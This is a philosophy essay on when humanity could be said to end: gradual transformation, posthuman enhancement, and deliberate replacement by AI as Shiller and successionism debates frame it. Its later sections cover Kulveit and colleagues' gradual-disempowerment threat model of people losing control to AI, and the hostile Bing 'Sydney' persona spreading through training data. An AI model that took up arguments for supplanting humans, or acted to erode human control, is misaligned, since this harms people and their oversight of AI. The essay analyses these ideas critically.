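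In the Stupid Virus case, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. People still belong to *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer use complex language, write music or make scientific discoveries. In a variant, people depend on technology so heavily that they lose their intelligence. This variant comes closest to the transformation series, because it requires no disaster and could take many generations. Parfit described a group of people who care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Finneron-Burns argues that this group should not prefer the Stupid Virus outcome to extinction, since these achievements stop either way.

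Hell on Earth is a world in which every life is wretched, for example because of climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. If flourishing is part of what humanity is, then humanity has ended in this world. If flourishing is instead what makes humanity valuable, then humanity still exists but there is less reason to preserve it. Frick argues in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) that humanity has a value of its own and that sustaining it is the right response to that value. Finneron-Burns finds it unclear which description Frick would accept.

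She makes flourishing part of the definition, which has an awkward result. If a world dictatorship made everyone miserable for 60 years and then fell, and the survivors' grandchildren thrived, humanity would have stopped existing and then started again, though the species never died out. She could require the misery to be permanent, but then whether humanity exists under the dictatorship would depend on what happens after it.

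In the last case, people transfer their minds to machines, or conscious artificial intelligences replace them. The machines reason, create art, make discoveries and have emotions, and they may live longer than people and suffer less. If humanity were only reason, culture and flourishing, it would continue without human bodies. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord accept something close to this, because they define humanity broadly enough to include such beings. Derek Shiller goes further and argues that humans should engineer their own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives. Finneron-Burns thinks humanity would be gone, but concedes that anyone who says so must explain why human bodies matter.

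### Why the human form matters to us

Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity has ended in all four cases. To explain why she includes bodies, she borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots compose the music, but it can matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

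Williams argued for the importance of being human in a lecture. In his summary, quoted in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he rejects the charge that favouring humans is a prejudice like racism or sexism. He says that this charge comes from projecting human attitudes onto the universe, and that human activities can have or lack significance only from a human point of view. Speaking of Research's blog post *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) applies his argument to an attack by hostile aliens, where he thinks "Which side are you on?" is the only question left.

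Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who favours enhancement, objects that Williams underestimates how much this loyalty resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Christopher Grau defends Williams against both complaints in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. A set of university teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, contains a simpler objection. Someone can deny that humans are more important than other creatures while speaking from a human point of view, so giving up the cosmic point of view does not settle the matter. Loyalty to humans is one group loyalty among others, and people still have to work out which are acceptable.

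Gradual change makes this loyalty harder to apply, because the transformation series never divides people into two sides as an alien attack does. People at stage 40 had parents at about stage 39 and will raise children at about stage 41, and they will presumably feel kinship with both, so the group people call "us" changes from stage to stage. Someone at stage 0 has a reason of Williams's kind to want descendants who are human in the present sense, and someone at stage 60 has the same kind of reason to want descendants like the people of stage 60. Williams's argument explains why present people might care about the human form, but it gives people at different stages reasons to protect different forms.

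### Several thresholds in place of one

Nobody can say exactly how many humans it takes to make humanity, and Finneron-Burns counts this against the dictionary definition. But her own definition is vague too. She doesn't specify how far a body may depart from the present human form, how much reason or culture people need, or how many of them must flourish. She also excludes the tiny remnant because so few people are unlikely to flourish or make progress, which again raises the question of how many are enough. A vague definition can still be a good one, since vague words have clear cases. But if vagueness doesn't count against her definition, it shouldn't count against the dictionary's either.

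Her definition also requires every condition to hold at once, so humanity ends when any one of them fails. In the transformation series, the body score can stand for human bodies and the capacities score, roughly, for reason and culture. None of the scores measures flourishing, so suppose everyone flourishes throughout. As before, a score of 80 or more counts as clearly enough and a score of 20 or less as clearly too little. The results depend on how fast each score falls.

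| Points lost per step (body, capacities, decisions) | Humanity clearly exists up to | Humanity is clearly gone from |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Stage 20 | Stage 80 |
| 2, 1, 1 | Stage 10 | Stage 40 |
| 1, 2, 1 | Stage 10 | Stage 40 |
| 1, 1, 5 | Stage 20 | Stage 80 |

When the body score falls twice as fast, the beings at stage 40 still have a capacities score of 60. They may tell jokes and mourn their dead much as people do now, but humanity has ended because their bodies have changed too much. When capacities fall twice as fast, humanity ends at the same stage, among people who look fairly normal. These losses are quite different, and someone might regret one far more than the other.

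The last row, the earlier case of ordinary people in charge of nothing, shows a gap in the definition, which doesn't require people to have control over decisions. Losing control might make people miserable or dull their minds, and then humanity would end for that reason. But a contented, cultured population governed completely by machines would still count as humanity.

### A difference in kind

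These thresholds are vague because bodies, reason and culture can all change by degrees. An essentialist can reply that being human does not come in degrees. *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?* (Oderberg, 2014) revives Aristotle's definition of the human being as a rational animal. An animal has a living body with senses, and a rational animal can also think in abstract concepts. Oderberg argues that abstract thought brings language with it, and that together they make morality, humour, planning and political life possible.

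He classifies organisms by their appearance, structure and characteristic functions, and he regards ancestry as irrelevant. Chemists, he points out, classify hydrogen by its structure and behaviour, although physicists can trace its origin to the first minutes after the Big Bang. His main premise is an old scholastic maxim that a difference of more or less does not change the species. He uses it to argue that technology could never produce a superhuman species:

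1. An enhanced human has more rationality (by knowing more, for example) or more animality (by being stronger).
2. Having more of either is a difference of degree.
3. No difference of degree can make a difference of species.
4. So an enhanced human is still human.

The only superior beings outside the species would be disembodied spirits, such as angels, or God, and engineers cannot turn anyone into either.

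Oderberg imagines Glog, an alien with three heads full of liquid hydrogen and twelve tentacles around a ball of clay. Glog sucks in helium through a glass tube and moves by magnetic levitation. Because it also thinks, wonders and plans, Oderberg counts it as human. He would also count a mind transferred to a computer, if such a transfer is possible, since the uploaded person would need some kind of body and sense organs to function. He and Finneron-Burns therefore disagree about machines, even though both tie humanity to human beings. By contrast, John Locke thought that a rational parrot would be a person but not a man, because the idea of a man includes a body of a certain shape. Oderberg admits that nearly every philosopher since Locke and Leibniz has agreed with them.

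On Oderberg's view, the body score can fall to zero without ending humanity, as long as the beings still have living bodies of some sort. Humanity ends only if the beings lose the capacity for abstract thought. If each being either has that capacity or lacks it, the series has a sharp line.

But Oderberg's main premise closely resembles the tolerance premise. Suppose that the beings at stage 100 cannot reason and that their ancestors lost the ability gradually, with each loss a difference of degree. If no difference of degree can change the species, then applying the premise 100 times makes the beings at stage 100 human. Oderberg cannot accept this, since they are not rational animals. He would have to say that the step from a trace of reason to none is a difference in kind, however small it looks. Some generation without reason would then have had parents who could reason. His paper is about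 gains in ability and does not argue that rationality must disappear in this way. The origin of the species poses the same problem in reverse. Oderberg suggests that *Homo habilis* may have been rational and therefore human, but the same question then arises about the parents of the first rational animal.

A transhumanist might also answer that the dispute is only about a word, since an enhanced being would have the same powers whether or not anyone called it human. Oderberg replies that the classification matters if enhanced people ever try to dominate the rest, because that conflict would be a civil war, and civil wars are usually more bitter than wars against outsiders. But he concedes that people might not recognize it as a civil war. If the bitterness depends on whom people regard as their own kind, they have little reason on this account to care which classification is correct.

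### Moderate and radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar tries to draw a line without relying on an essence. Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar calls an enhancement moderate if it improves important abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings, and radical if it takes them far beyond that. His benchmarks are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment (1875–1997). Agar supports moderate enhancement and opposes radical enhancement.

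His main reason is that radical enhancement could make people lose much of what they value. He holds that experiences rightly valued by one species may be worthless to another, and he wants humans to judge enhancements by human standards. He also worries about enhancements that change those standards. A radically enhanced person may be glad of the change afterwards, but her approval comes from values that the procedure gave her. He fears that people with greatly extended lives would become terrified of death, care less about those they now love, and perhaps cease to be the same individuals.

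Blackford notes a grey area between moderate and radical enhancement. People could debate whether a drug that let someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds was a moderate or radical enhancement, but a device that gave a runner the speed of a cheetah would clearly be radical. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Agar accepts that the boundary may be vague and rests his case on clear examples of radical enhancement. Such examples are enough for someone deciding whether to make a single enormous change, but they are much less helpful for a population that changes only gradually.

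Bolt's 100-metre record is 9.58 seconds. If runners improved on it by a hundredth of a second at a time, they would reach 5 seconds after 458 improvements, each only slightly beyond what was possible before. Agar's definition of radical enhancement depends on what is "currently" possible. If that level rises as people improve, all 458 changes are moderate. If it stays fixed at what people can do today, the later changes are radical, but there is still a grey area between moderate and radical. Blackford recommends this gradual route. He thinks the path to radical enhancement must go through moderate enhancement, with pauses for each generation to take stock.

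The philosopher John Danaher similarly asked Agar whether the change could be gradual, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar answers that people should resist a bad outcome even if it arrives slowly. Dementia is more frightening when it comes on suddenly, but gradual dementia is still worth preventing. Agar is surely right about that, but the comparison assumes that the end state is bad, which supporters of radical enhancement deny. Danaher also pointed out that genetically altered children would be born into a posthuman life. If each generation in the transformation series is born with its small changes, hardly anyone goes through the upheaval that Agar fears. Agar can still object that the later generations will have lost things that people now value.

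Blackford doubts that shared human values include a wish to remain human. He thinks that people may naturally chafe at their limits, and that it is reasonable to be dissatisfied with disease or the decline of old age. Williams was more suspicious of such ambitions. In a passage that Speaking of Research quotes, he warned that "hopes for self-improvement can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred". Blackford's reply to critics who make similar charges is that someone can want people to be less violent without hating humanity.

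### Who could have children with whom

Agar also separates humans from their successors using the biological species concept, which defines a species as a population whose members can breed with each other but not with outsiders. He thinks that radical enhancement would probably create barriers to breeding. Blackford is unconvinced, because the barriers Agar describes are mostly psychological. Ageless people might prefer to marry each other, as rich people in Hollywood do, without becoming a separate species.

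A physical barrier would be more convincing. In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda proposes that genetic enhancement divides humans and posthumans into separate groups when mixed couples can no longer produce viable offspring. This criterion works fairly well if both populations are alive at the same time, because they would then be separate breeding populations regardless of how anyone feels about their appearance.

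The transformation series need not split in two, however. Rueda expects the transition from human to posthuman to be gradual. Suppose that two beings can have children together if they are no more than 30 stages apart. Parents and children are always within that range, so no generation is cut off from the next. A person from stage 0 could have children with someone from stage 30 but not with someone from stage 31, so if stage 0 is the standard, humanity ends after stage 30. If stage 10 is the standard, it ends after stage 40. The people of stage 70 would place the beginning of their own kind at stage 40.

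Belonging to the same species is supposed to be transitive, but the ability to interbreed is not. Stage 0 can breed with stage 30, and stage 30 with stage 60, but stage 0 cannot breed with stage 60. Ring species have the same structure, yet biologists place the *Ensatina* salamanders of California, Oderberg's example, in a single species. The criterion therefore gives no single crossing point. People could choose present-day humans as the standard, but nothing in the fertility test requires that choice. The limit of 30 stages is also artificially exact, since fertility would probably decline gradually.

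Rueda mentions two other features that usually unite a species, shared ancestry and similar genomes. Ancestry connects every generation in an enhancement series to the one before, and genomes can change a little at a time, so neither marks a point where a new species begins. He also concedes that moderate enhancements might eventually produce another species, and leaves the problem for future research. Delegating every important decision to machines would not make people any less able to breed with each other.

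### Generations that begin from nothing

Frick describes a case in which none of these biological changes occurs, but each generation lives without knowing that another came before it and has to start from scratch. He writes that the species survives but "a lot of what we mean by ‘humanity’ is lost". Finneron-Burns takes the lost part to be people's knowledge of past and future generations and their connections with them.

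Her own definition does not clearly settle this case. The people have human bodies, can reason, might live happily, and could tell stories and make music. But no one could build on earlier work, so their culture would never contain more than a single generation could invent. Whether that is enough culture for humanity to survive is another threshold question. The biological tests detect no loss, because people from any two generations could have children together if they met.

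Unlike Frick's generations, who keep their human nature but lose their history, the generations in the transformation series can keep their history while their nature changes. The beings at stage 70 might know who their ancestors were, read their books and finish projects that people at stage 0 began. Someone who thinks Frick's isolated generations have lost much of their humanity has some reason to think those beings have kept part of theirs.

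## The view that changed successors can carry humanity on

Several philosophers think that descendants like those at stage 70 can carry humanity on, however strange their bodies and minds have become. By their definitions, humanity survives as long as the right kind of successor exists, whether or not it belongs to the species *Homo sapiens*.

### Humanity without the species

The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is central to Nick Bostrom's work on existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out such life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this definition, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* is not an existential disaster if something intelligent carries on and does well. Bostrom uses the term "crunches" for futures in which human life continues but permanently loses the chance to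 develop into something posthuman. In his terms, a society that stopped the transformation series at stage 5 and kept everyone healthy there forever would have caused an existential disaster, while one that went on to stage 100 and built a splendid civilization would not.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord similarly counts any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to as part of humanity. A moral agent is, roughly, a being that can understand reasons for and against an action and act on them. This category is narrower than Bostrom's "intelligent life", since a brilliant machine that could not understand moral reasons would be intelligent life but not a moral agent.

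The best argument for such definitions is that the things people would hate to lose don't seem to depend on the species. If archaeologists discovered that the people who composed the *Epic of Gilgamesh* belonged to a sister species that could not have had children with modern humans, few readers would conclude that the poem was part of somebody else's history, or that its grief and friendship mattered less. Anyone who agrees has some reason to view future successors the same way. Finneron-Burns replies that people can reasonably care about their own kind. That gives them a reason to prefer human successors, but it doesn't show that other successors would be worth less.

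Danaher, who questioned Agar about gradual enhancement, adds that people alive today have a stake in having successors. He argues that creating artificial offspring, such as intelligent robots, could make our lives more meaningful, partly because much of the meaning in our lives depends on human-like lives continuing after we die.

This kind of definition removes the problem of the last human body. If the last clear member of *Homo sapiens* dies at stage 60 but moral agents descended from her cousins survive, humanity in Ord's sense continues, whatever the body score. The decision score also matters less, because it counts only decisions made by people. If a machine is a moral agent and therefore part of humanity, its decisions are humanity's decisions too.

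### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) uses the same thought to argue for replacing humans on purpose. He begins by assuming that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human defects. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, so people age, want things they can't have and treat each other cruelly. Designers would not need to copy these defects.

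Shiller adds a moral premise to these, the Future Beneficence Principle. The principle is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so at comparatively little sacrifice to themselves, even if this changes who will exist. He supports it with the example of climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to overheat the planet for a small economic gain. But doing so would also affect who met whom and which children were born, so the people living in the hotter world would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are worth living, the choice has not made them worse off. It must therefore be wrong because it brings about a lower level of well-being when a higher one was available, and Shiller argues that the same reasoning should count in favour of bringing about a higher level.

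Shiller expects artificial beings to get more well-being than humans out of limited land, energy and effort. He concludes that people should let the human race end and give its resources to these better-off successors. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each generation might be much smaller than the one before. If eight billion people halved their numbers in each generation, only one person would be left after about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The last human death would have an exact date, but Shiller would attach little importance to it, and he points out that the last humans could have their artificial offspring for company.

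He considers the objection that imperfection gives human life its depth. He answers that this may be true, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if people happened to have just the right amount of misery, and designers could give artificial beings whatever amount was best. Improving human beings would meet his standard less well, because human bodies are hard to repair and expensive to feed. He replies to those who value diversity that artificial beings could vary far more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain.

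Shiller accepts that a sceptic could treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is the one about consciousness, because the exchange produces no well-being if the successors feel nothing. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to think that we could never know whether artificial minds had been created. He answers that this does not affect the moral question, because better knowledge of minds might remove the doubt. That is a fair philosophical answer, but while the doubt lasted, it would surely be decisive for a population choosing whether to stop having children.

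### The heap argument returns

Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" avoids the heap problem if intelligence never declines, but it also covers a civilization of clever beings that care only about copying themselves, which few people would regard as humanity carried on. Bostrom would count that future as a disaster because of the lost potential. That judgment depends on the word "drastically" in his definition, which raises the heap problem again because a loss can become drastic by small steps.

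He describes such a future himself. In what he calls a "whimper", a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps them only to a minuscule degree. Competition to settle space could cause this, because settlers who put all their resources into launching more probes would outnumber those who stopped to enjoy themselves. Suppose a civilization devotes half its resources to art, friendship and play, and competition reduces that share by one hundredth of its current size each century. The share falls from 50% to 49.5% in the first century, to about 18% after 100 centuries, and to about 0.3% after 500. By then it is surely minuscule, but no century stands out as the one in which it became so.

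Moral agency has the same problem. Children acquire it gradually, with no exact moment at which a child becomes a moral agent. A population could also lose it gradually, if its members went from weighing reasons for themselves to following rules their ancestors had worked out, and finally to behaving well without understanding why. If moral agency requires consciousness, Pummer's point about consciousness might supply a sharp boundary between beings that feel something and beings that feel nothing. But that boundary wouldn't settle where moral agency begins, because a creature can have feelings without being a moral agent.

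A definition based on values or agency is therefore about as vague as one based on bodies. Its advantage is that the property that fades is one people have reason to care about. Parfit's calm attitude towards borderline cases is easier to adopt when the only doubt is whether to use the word "human".

### Endorsement between generations

Another approach is to ask how each change came about. Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, opposes the deliberate replacement of humanity by AI. She agrees that a definition of value that included only biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects because she prefers her own kind, a preference she compares to love of family. She would not sterilize her relatives so that smarter and kinder strangers could take their place. Yet she accepts very gradual improvement, provided that each generation endorses the next, which descends from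 it, and no generation is "replaced" at any particular instant.

She illustrates the difference with two stories. In one, chimps evolve into humans. In the other, chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. The final population might be equally admirable in both, but she finds only the first story acceptable. *Unpicking extinction* draws a related contrast. It grants that *Homo sapiens* would be extinct if humanity gradually turned into something else, but finds nothing obviously bad about that. If a splinter group of superhumans killed everyone else, however, it would consider them murderers and not worthy successors.

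The chimp story supports descent much more than it supports endorsement, since no ape considered and approved the arrival of humans. Endorsement matters more in Panickssery's other example, in which she edits herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant. She is unsure but thinks she might accept this if she could seriously reflect on and endorse each step.

Like the ability to interbreed, such endorsement can hold between neighbours without holding across the whole series. Suppose values lie on a scale, starting at zero for generation 0 and rising by 5 points with each generation, and every generation endorses values up to 10 points from its own. Generation 0 endorses its children, at 5 points, and its grandchildren, at 10, but not its great-grandchildren, at 15. Each generation still endorses the next, however long the series runs, and by generation 20 values have moved 100 points.

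Requiring more people to agree is an obvious remedy. The table shows the fastest steady change in values that various rules would allow if everyone still accepts a difference of up to 10 points.

| Who must endorse each new generation | Largest shift per generation | Generations needed to move 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 10 points | 10 |
| Parents and grandparents | 5 points | 20 |
| Parents, grandparents and great-grandparents | About 3.3 points | 30 |
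| Generation 0, for ever | No steady shift possible | Never, since values stay within 10 points of the start |

Adding older relatives slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Only a fixed judge, such as generation 0, sets a limit, and generation 0 would ordinarily die long before most of the decisions came up. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how advanced AI could change this. New technology might greatly extend lifespans, so the first generation might still be around to object. People might also be able to choose the preferences of their children and of the AI systems they build, and so pass on their values perfectly. Values would then not shift between generations and the heap problem would disappear, but any moral mistakes of the generation that made the choice could last as long as its descendants.

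The example also treats a generation as if it had a single opinion. A comment under *Why I am not a successionist* suggests that most people might, after reflection, come to regard having an unenhanced child as child abuse. The majority would then endorse the next generation, while a minority would lose the chance to have the children they wanted.

Even sincere and unanimous endorsement might be poor evidence that a change is good. Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that cultural evolution will therefore favour ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as something other than a catastrophe. People could adopt such a view because it relieves their distress. That would not make the view false, but it would make their approval weaker evidence that it is true.

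Panickssery's condition of serious reflection may help with some of this. If generation 0 reflects on where its children's values are likely to lead, it can approve of the children and still object to the process they will continue. But generation 0 is then judging a whole series of generations, and each generation's endorsement of the next no longer makes the change legitimate.

### Three judges of the end state

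Suppose the drift stops at generation 20, with values 100 points from where they started. Whether this is a good outcome depends on who judges it.

If generation 0 is the judge, the outcome is unacceptable, since it lies 90 points beyond anything that generation would endorse. But this choice assumes that one generation's values have authority over beings who do not share them, and it is hard to explain why the present generation should be the one with that authority. Europeans in 1500 would have rejected much of what their descendants now believe about religion and the position of women, and few of those descendants think this disapproval should have bound them.

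If generation 20 is the judge, the outcome is fine, because it measures drift from its own values and finds zero points. The same would be true if the drift had stopped at 40 points or at 1,000. Choosing this judge assumes that those who live a life are best placed to evaluate it, which is often sensible, since they know it from the inside. But if a judge would approve of any end state, its approval is no evidence that this one is good, and the problem is worse if someone designed the judge to be content.

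The remaining option is a standard that doesn't depend on what any generation values. Suppose one exists and places the best values at 60 points. The drift then improves values until generation 12 and worsens them afterward. Generation 20 is still better than generation 0, because it is 40 points from the best values rather than 60. Generation 0 would have stopped the drift at 10 points and missed most of the improvement, while endorsement between parents and children let it continue for eight generations too many.

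This option assumes that an independent standard exists and that somebody can find it. Shiller relies on one when he compares human and artificial lives by their well-being. Critics of replacement may need one too. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* notes that an AI civilization would probably continue after a takeover, so anyone who calls the takeover bad in the long term must judge that civilization to be worse than a human-controlled one. It compares this to judging whether the world would go better under American or Chinese hegemony. Someone who judges by generation 0's values can conclude that the AI civilization would be worse just by showing that its values differ, but someone who uses an independent standard must also show that the difference is a change for the worse.

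### Rueda's duty to create something better

An independent standard can also produce a duty to change. Savulescu has proposed that prospective parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Rueda extends this to the whole species with his Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, under which humanity has a moral duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence "substantially more valuable than its predecessors". On a strictly impartial view, it makes no difference which species enjoys the well-being. If each posthuman life contained twice as much well-being as a human life, five billion posthumans would have more in total than eight billion humans. Human extinction could then be part of the duty, which would be unusual because the collective agent that carried it out would no longer exist.

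Rueda states the principle to test it, but ultimately rejects it. His replacement objection concerns the transition. Many people would refuse to take part, unequal access to enhancement could create new hierarchies, and humans and posthumans might have to live side by side with no assurance of peace. A defender can say that good policy would reduce these problems and that a mixed world might still be better than one without posthumans. Rueda answers that a mixed world would not fulfil the principle, whose goal is complete replacement.

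The intergenerational justice objection is that earlier generations would make sacrifices for benefits that only posthumans received. Money spent on enhancing everyone would not be available for urgent problems such as poverty, and an asteroid could end the project halfway, after people had already made sacrifices. The defender answers that earlier generations would benefit somewhat too, and that posthuman lives might be so good for so long that they outweighed the sacrifice. Rueda thinks it unfair and irrational to bet so much on beings who may never exist. His objection is strongest against a crash programme. If each generation in a transformation series paid for and enjoyed its own small improvements, the people alive when an asteroid struck would have lost little by taking part.

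Rueda's alignment objection is that posthumans may not value what people now want to give them. A defender can point out that humans improve the lives of other animals without sharing their outlook. But scientists can study what existing animals prefer, while posthumans don't exist yet and might have elaborate views of their own about how to live. Bostrom answers that people already value intelligence, health and long life, and so have reason to want much more of them. Rueda replies with a comparison Bostrom himself has used. If a chimpanzee can hardly imagine what it is like to have human abilities, humans are in a poor position to say what posthumans will care about.

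The alignment objection is the most damaging, because large enough benefits could in theory outweigh transition costs and unfairness, but only if someone can say what counts as a benefit. Rueda also mentions that posthumans might become dissatisfied with their own well-being and seek extinction in favour of something better still, and the principle sets no point at which they should stop. It is also unclear how the principle applies to gradual change. In a series of 100 small steps, each step might not produce an existence "substantially" more valuable than the last, even if all of them together do.

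### Vaccari's doubt about posthuman value

Vaccari takes a similar doubt further in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019). He criticizes the argument that people should become posthuman because it would be better for them, which he finds most fully developed in Bostrom's work. To call one state better than another, a person must be able to compare them. In Vaccari's example, someone who has never tried kite-surfing can still have good reasons to start, such as that it is safe and that she likes flying, because she already understands those reasons. Posthuman life can attract people in this way only if they can imagine posthumans as beings like themselves, with values that continue their own. Those values would also need a foundation that everyone could share.

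Vaccari argues that Bostrom's attempts to provide this foundation fail, which leaves posthumanity unintelligible, and that something unknown cannot be a reason for doing anything. Bostrom accepts that more distant forms of posthumanity are harder to make out, but thinks we can see "some of the nearer shores of posthumanity" well enough to make it plausible that becoming posthuman could be good for us.

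Gradual change makes both of them partly right. People may understand the lives of the next two generations well enough to want them, but have no idea what generation 20 would enjoy. Vaccari's argument therefore counts much more against adopting a distant posthuman state as a goal than against a single modest enhancement that people want for its own sake. But a series of such enhancements could lead to the distant state without anyone aiming for it.

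The doubt also applies to people who oppose enhancement because they expect a dreadful posthuman future. Vaccari notes that they argue the same way as the transhumanists but reach the opposite conclusion. If generation 0 cannot understand the values of generation 20, it has no basis for condemning them either, so in the example above it should have withheld judgment instead of rejecting them. It could still object to losing the things it has now, because it understands those.

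## The view that the catastrophe is lost influence, not changed nature

People could lose what influence they have over their societies without any change to their bodies or minds. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental improvements in AI could bring this about without a hostile machine or a sudden takeover, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. If they are right, one of the worst versions of the transformation series is one in which ordinary people control nothing by stage 20. Finneron-Burns's definition would still count those people as humanity if they flourished, but on the view that influence is what matters, the catastrophe may already have happened by then.

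### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want, though with many exceptions. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also depend on people to function, so whoever is in charge has to keep people fed, trained and more or less cooperative. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

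A shop sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for more than a century. If AI does the work, the wages stop, and companies have less reason to make what former workers want. Earlier machines did narrow tasks and left people the more complex work around them. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could do the complex work too. Firms that insisted on human oversight would then lose business to firms that didn't, and people would have less reason to train for jobs that machines might soon do. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything.

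People might still have an income from shares or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for an outcome in which people stay well off but their share of economic power shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and human consumers buy 70 of them. If output grows to 1,000 and human spending doubles to 140, people are twice as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 14%, and most of the economy now serves purposes other than human consumption.

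Culture depends on people in a different way. Recipes, religions and political ideologies have always spread through human minds, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to most cultural material, an idea could keep spreading among machines however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. But people did much of the spreading, because they found Sydney entertaining. The example shows that AI training can preserve a cultural pattern, but not that a culture can continue without people.

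States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to educate them, and one that depends on a citizen army has a reason to give its soldiers political rights. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. AI could weaken all of these constraints by producing most of the tax revenue and automating surveillance and weapons. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. This is the best-supported part of the argument, because such states exist. Still, Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, so a government's source of income does not determine how it treats people.

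### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on these systems to keep each other in check moves the problem somewhere else. For example, if companies stop paying wages, the state can tax them and give everyone an income. Citizens who live on these payments would then depend on the government, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. They would keep an income but lose a source of political leverage.

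Cultural protections have a similar weakness. A state that regulates AI content to protect its citizens from manipulation gains control over what they read and hear. Giving voters more power over the state would counter this, but it would also make the state more responsive to whatever voters had come to want under the influence of an AI-driven culture. Companies that profit from automation can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

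Nobody has to plan any of this. An AI company opposes a regulation that would reduce its profits, a government automates its army because its rival is doing so, and a man with an AI girlfriend argues that people should stop looking down on such relationships. Each acts for an understandable reason and makes it a little easier to do without people.

Kulveit and colleagues describe the links between systems as neutral towards human values, so the links can spread repairs as well as damage. Voters alarmed by unemployment could elect a government that restricts automation, which could preserve the jobs that give workers bargaining power. The argument shows that checks and balances might fail, but not that a loss in one system will usually spread to the others.

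### What makes the loss a catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues count people as disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They think disempowerment becomes an existential catastrophe when it is worldwide and permanent, even without hunger or violence. People might live at least as well as they do now while nearly all economic activity went into computing projects that meant nothing to them. The catastrophe would be the loss of what humanity could otherwise have done, which is close to Ord's idea of lost potential. As a cultural parallel, Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the states that govern them.

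A harsher outcome, "absolute disempowerment", would threaten human lives. AI-run businesses need land, energy and raw materials, and could outbid people for them. If people's incomes doubled, as in the example above, but demand from AI businesses made land five times as expensive, they could afford only 40% as much land as before. Food would also become more expensive, and companies might stop maintaining supply chains for medicines if human customers were only a small part of the market. People might struggle to afford food even if entertainment, including unlimited virtual worlds, stayed cheap.

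Kulveit and colleagues also quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction, with the last deaths most likely between 2040 and 2050. These figures are one person's judgment. Unlike the transformation series, his scenario would have an exact end point, when the last human died, though the loss of control that caused the extinction would still have no exact date.

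The word "meaningfully" therefore brings back the heap problem. If people have meaningful influence when they account for 70% of spending, they surely still have it at 69%, and applying this tolerance premise repeatedly implies that they still have it at zero. Kulveit and colleagues offer no cutoff and list the search for critical thresholds among the questions that need research. The requirement that the loss be permanent might provide a firmer boundary, but only if people could tell when they had crossed it.

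### A benefits office

A hypothetical example shows how people could lose control of one task. A government office receives 1,000 disability claims a day and employs 100 caseworkers, who decide ten each. It buys software that reads each claim and recommends a decision. At first the caseworkers treat this as advice. The recommendations are usually sensible, so the office starts letting each one take effect the next day unless a caseworker objects. A caseworker can glance at 50 claims a day, so the office needs only 20 caseworkers and lays off the other 80.

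| Change | Who settles a claim | What it would take to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives advice | A caseworker | Switching the software off |
| Approval by default | The software, unless a caseworker objects | Hiring and training 80 caseworkers |
| Full automation | The software | Rebuilding the profession after the experienced staff have retired |
| Rules that only software can apply | The software | A new, simpler benefits law |
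| A legislature that cannot act without AI | The software | Nobody can both write the law and enforce it |

The first two changes are reversible, though the second is expensive to undo. The third is harder to reverse because the new staff would have nobody to learn from. After the fourth, the eligibility rules draw on thousands of pieces of data and change every week, so no number of trained caseworkers could apply them. The staff can no longer take the task back, but the legislature can by passing a law that people can follow, until the last change removes that option.

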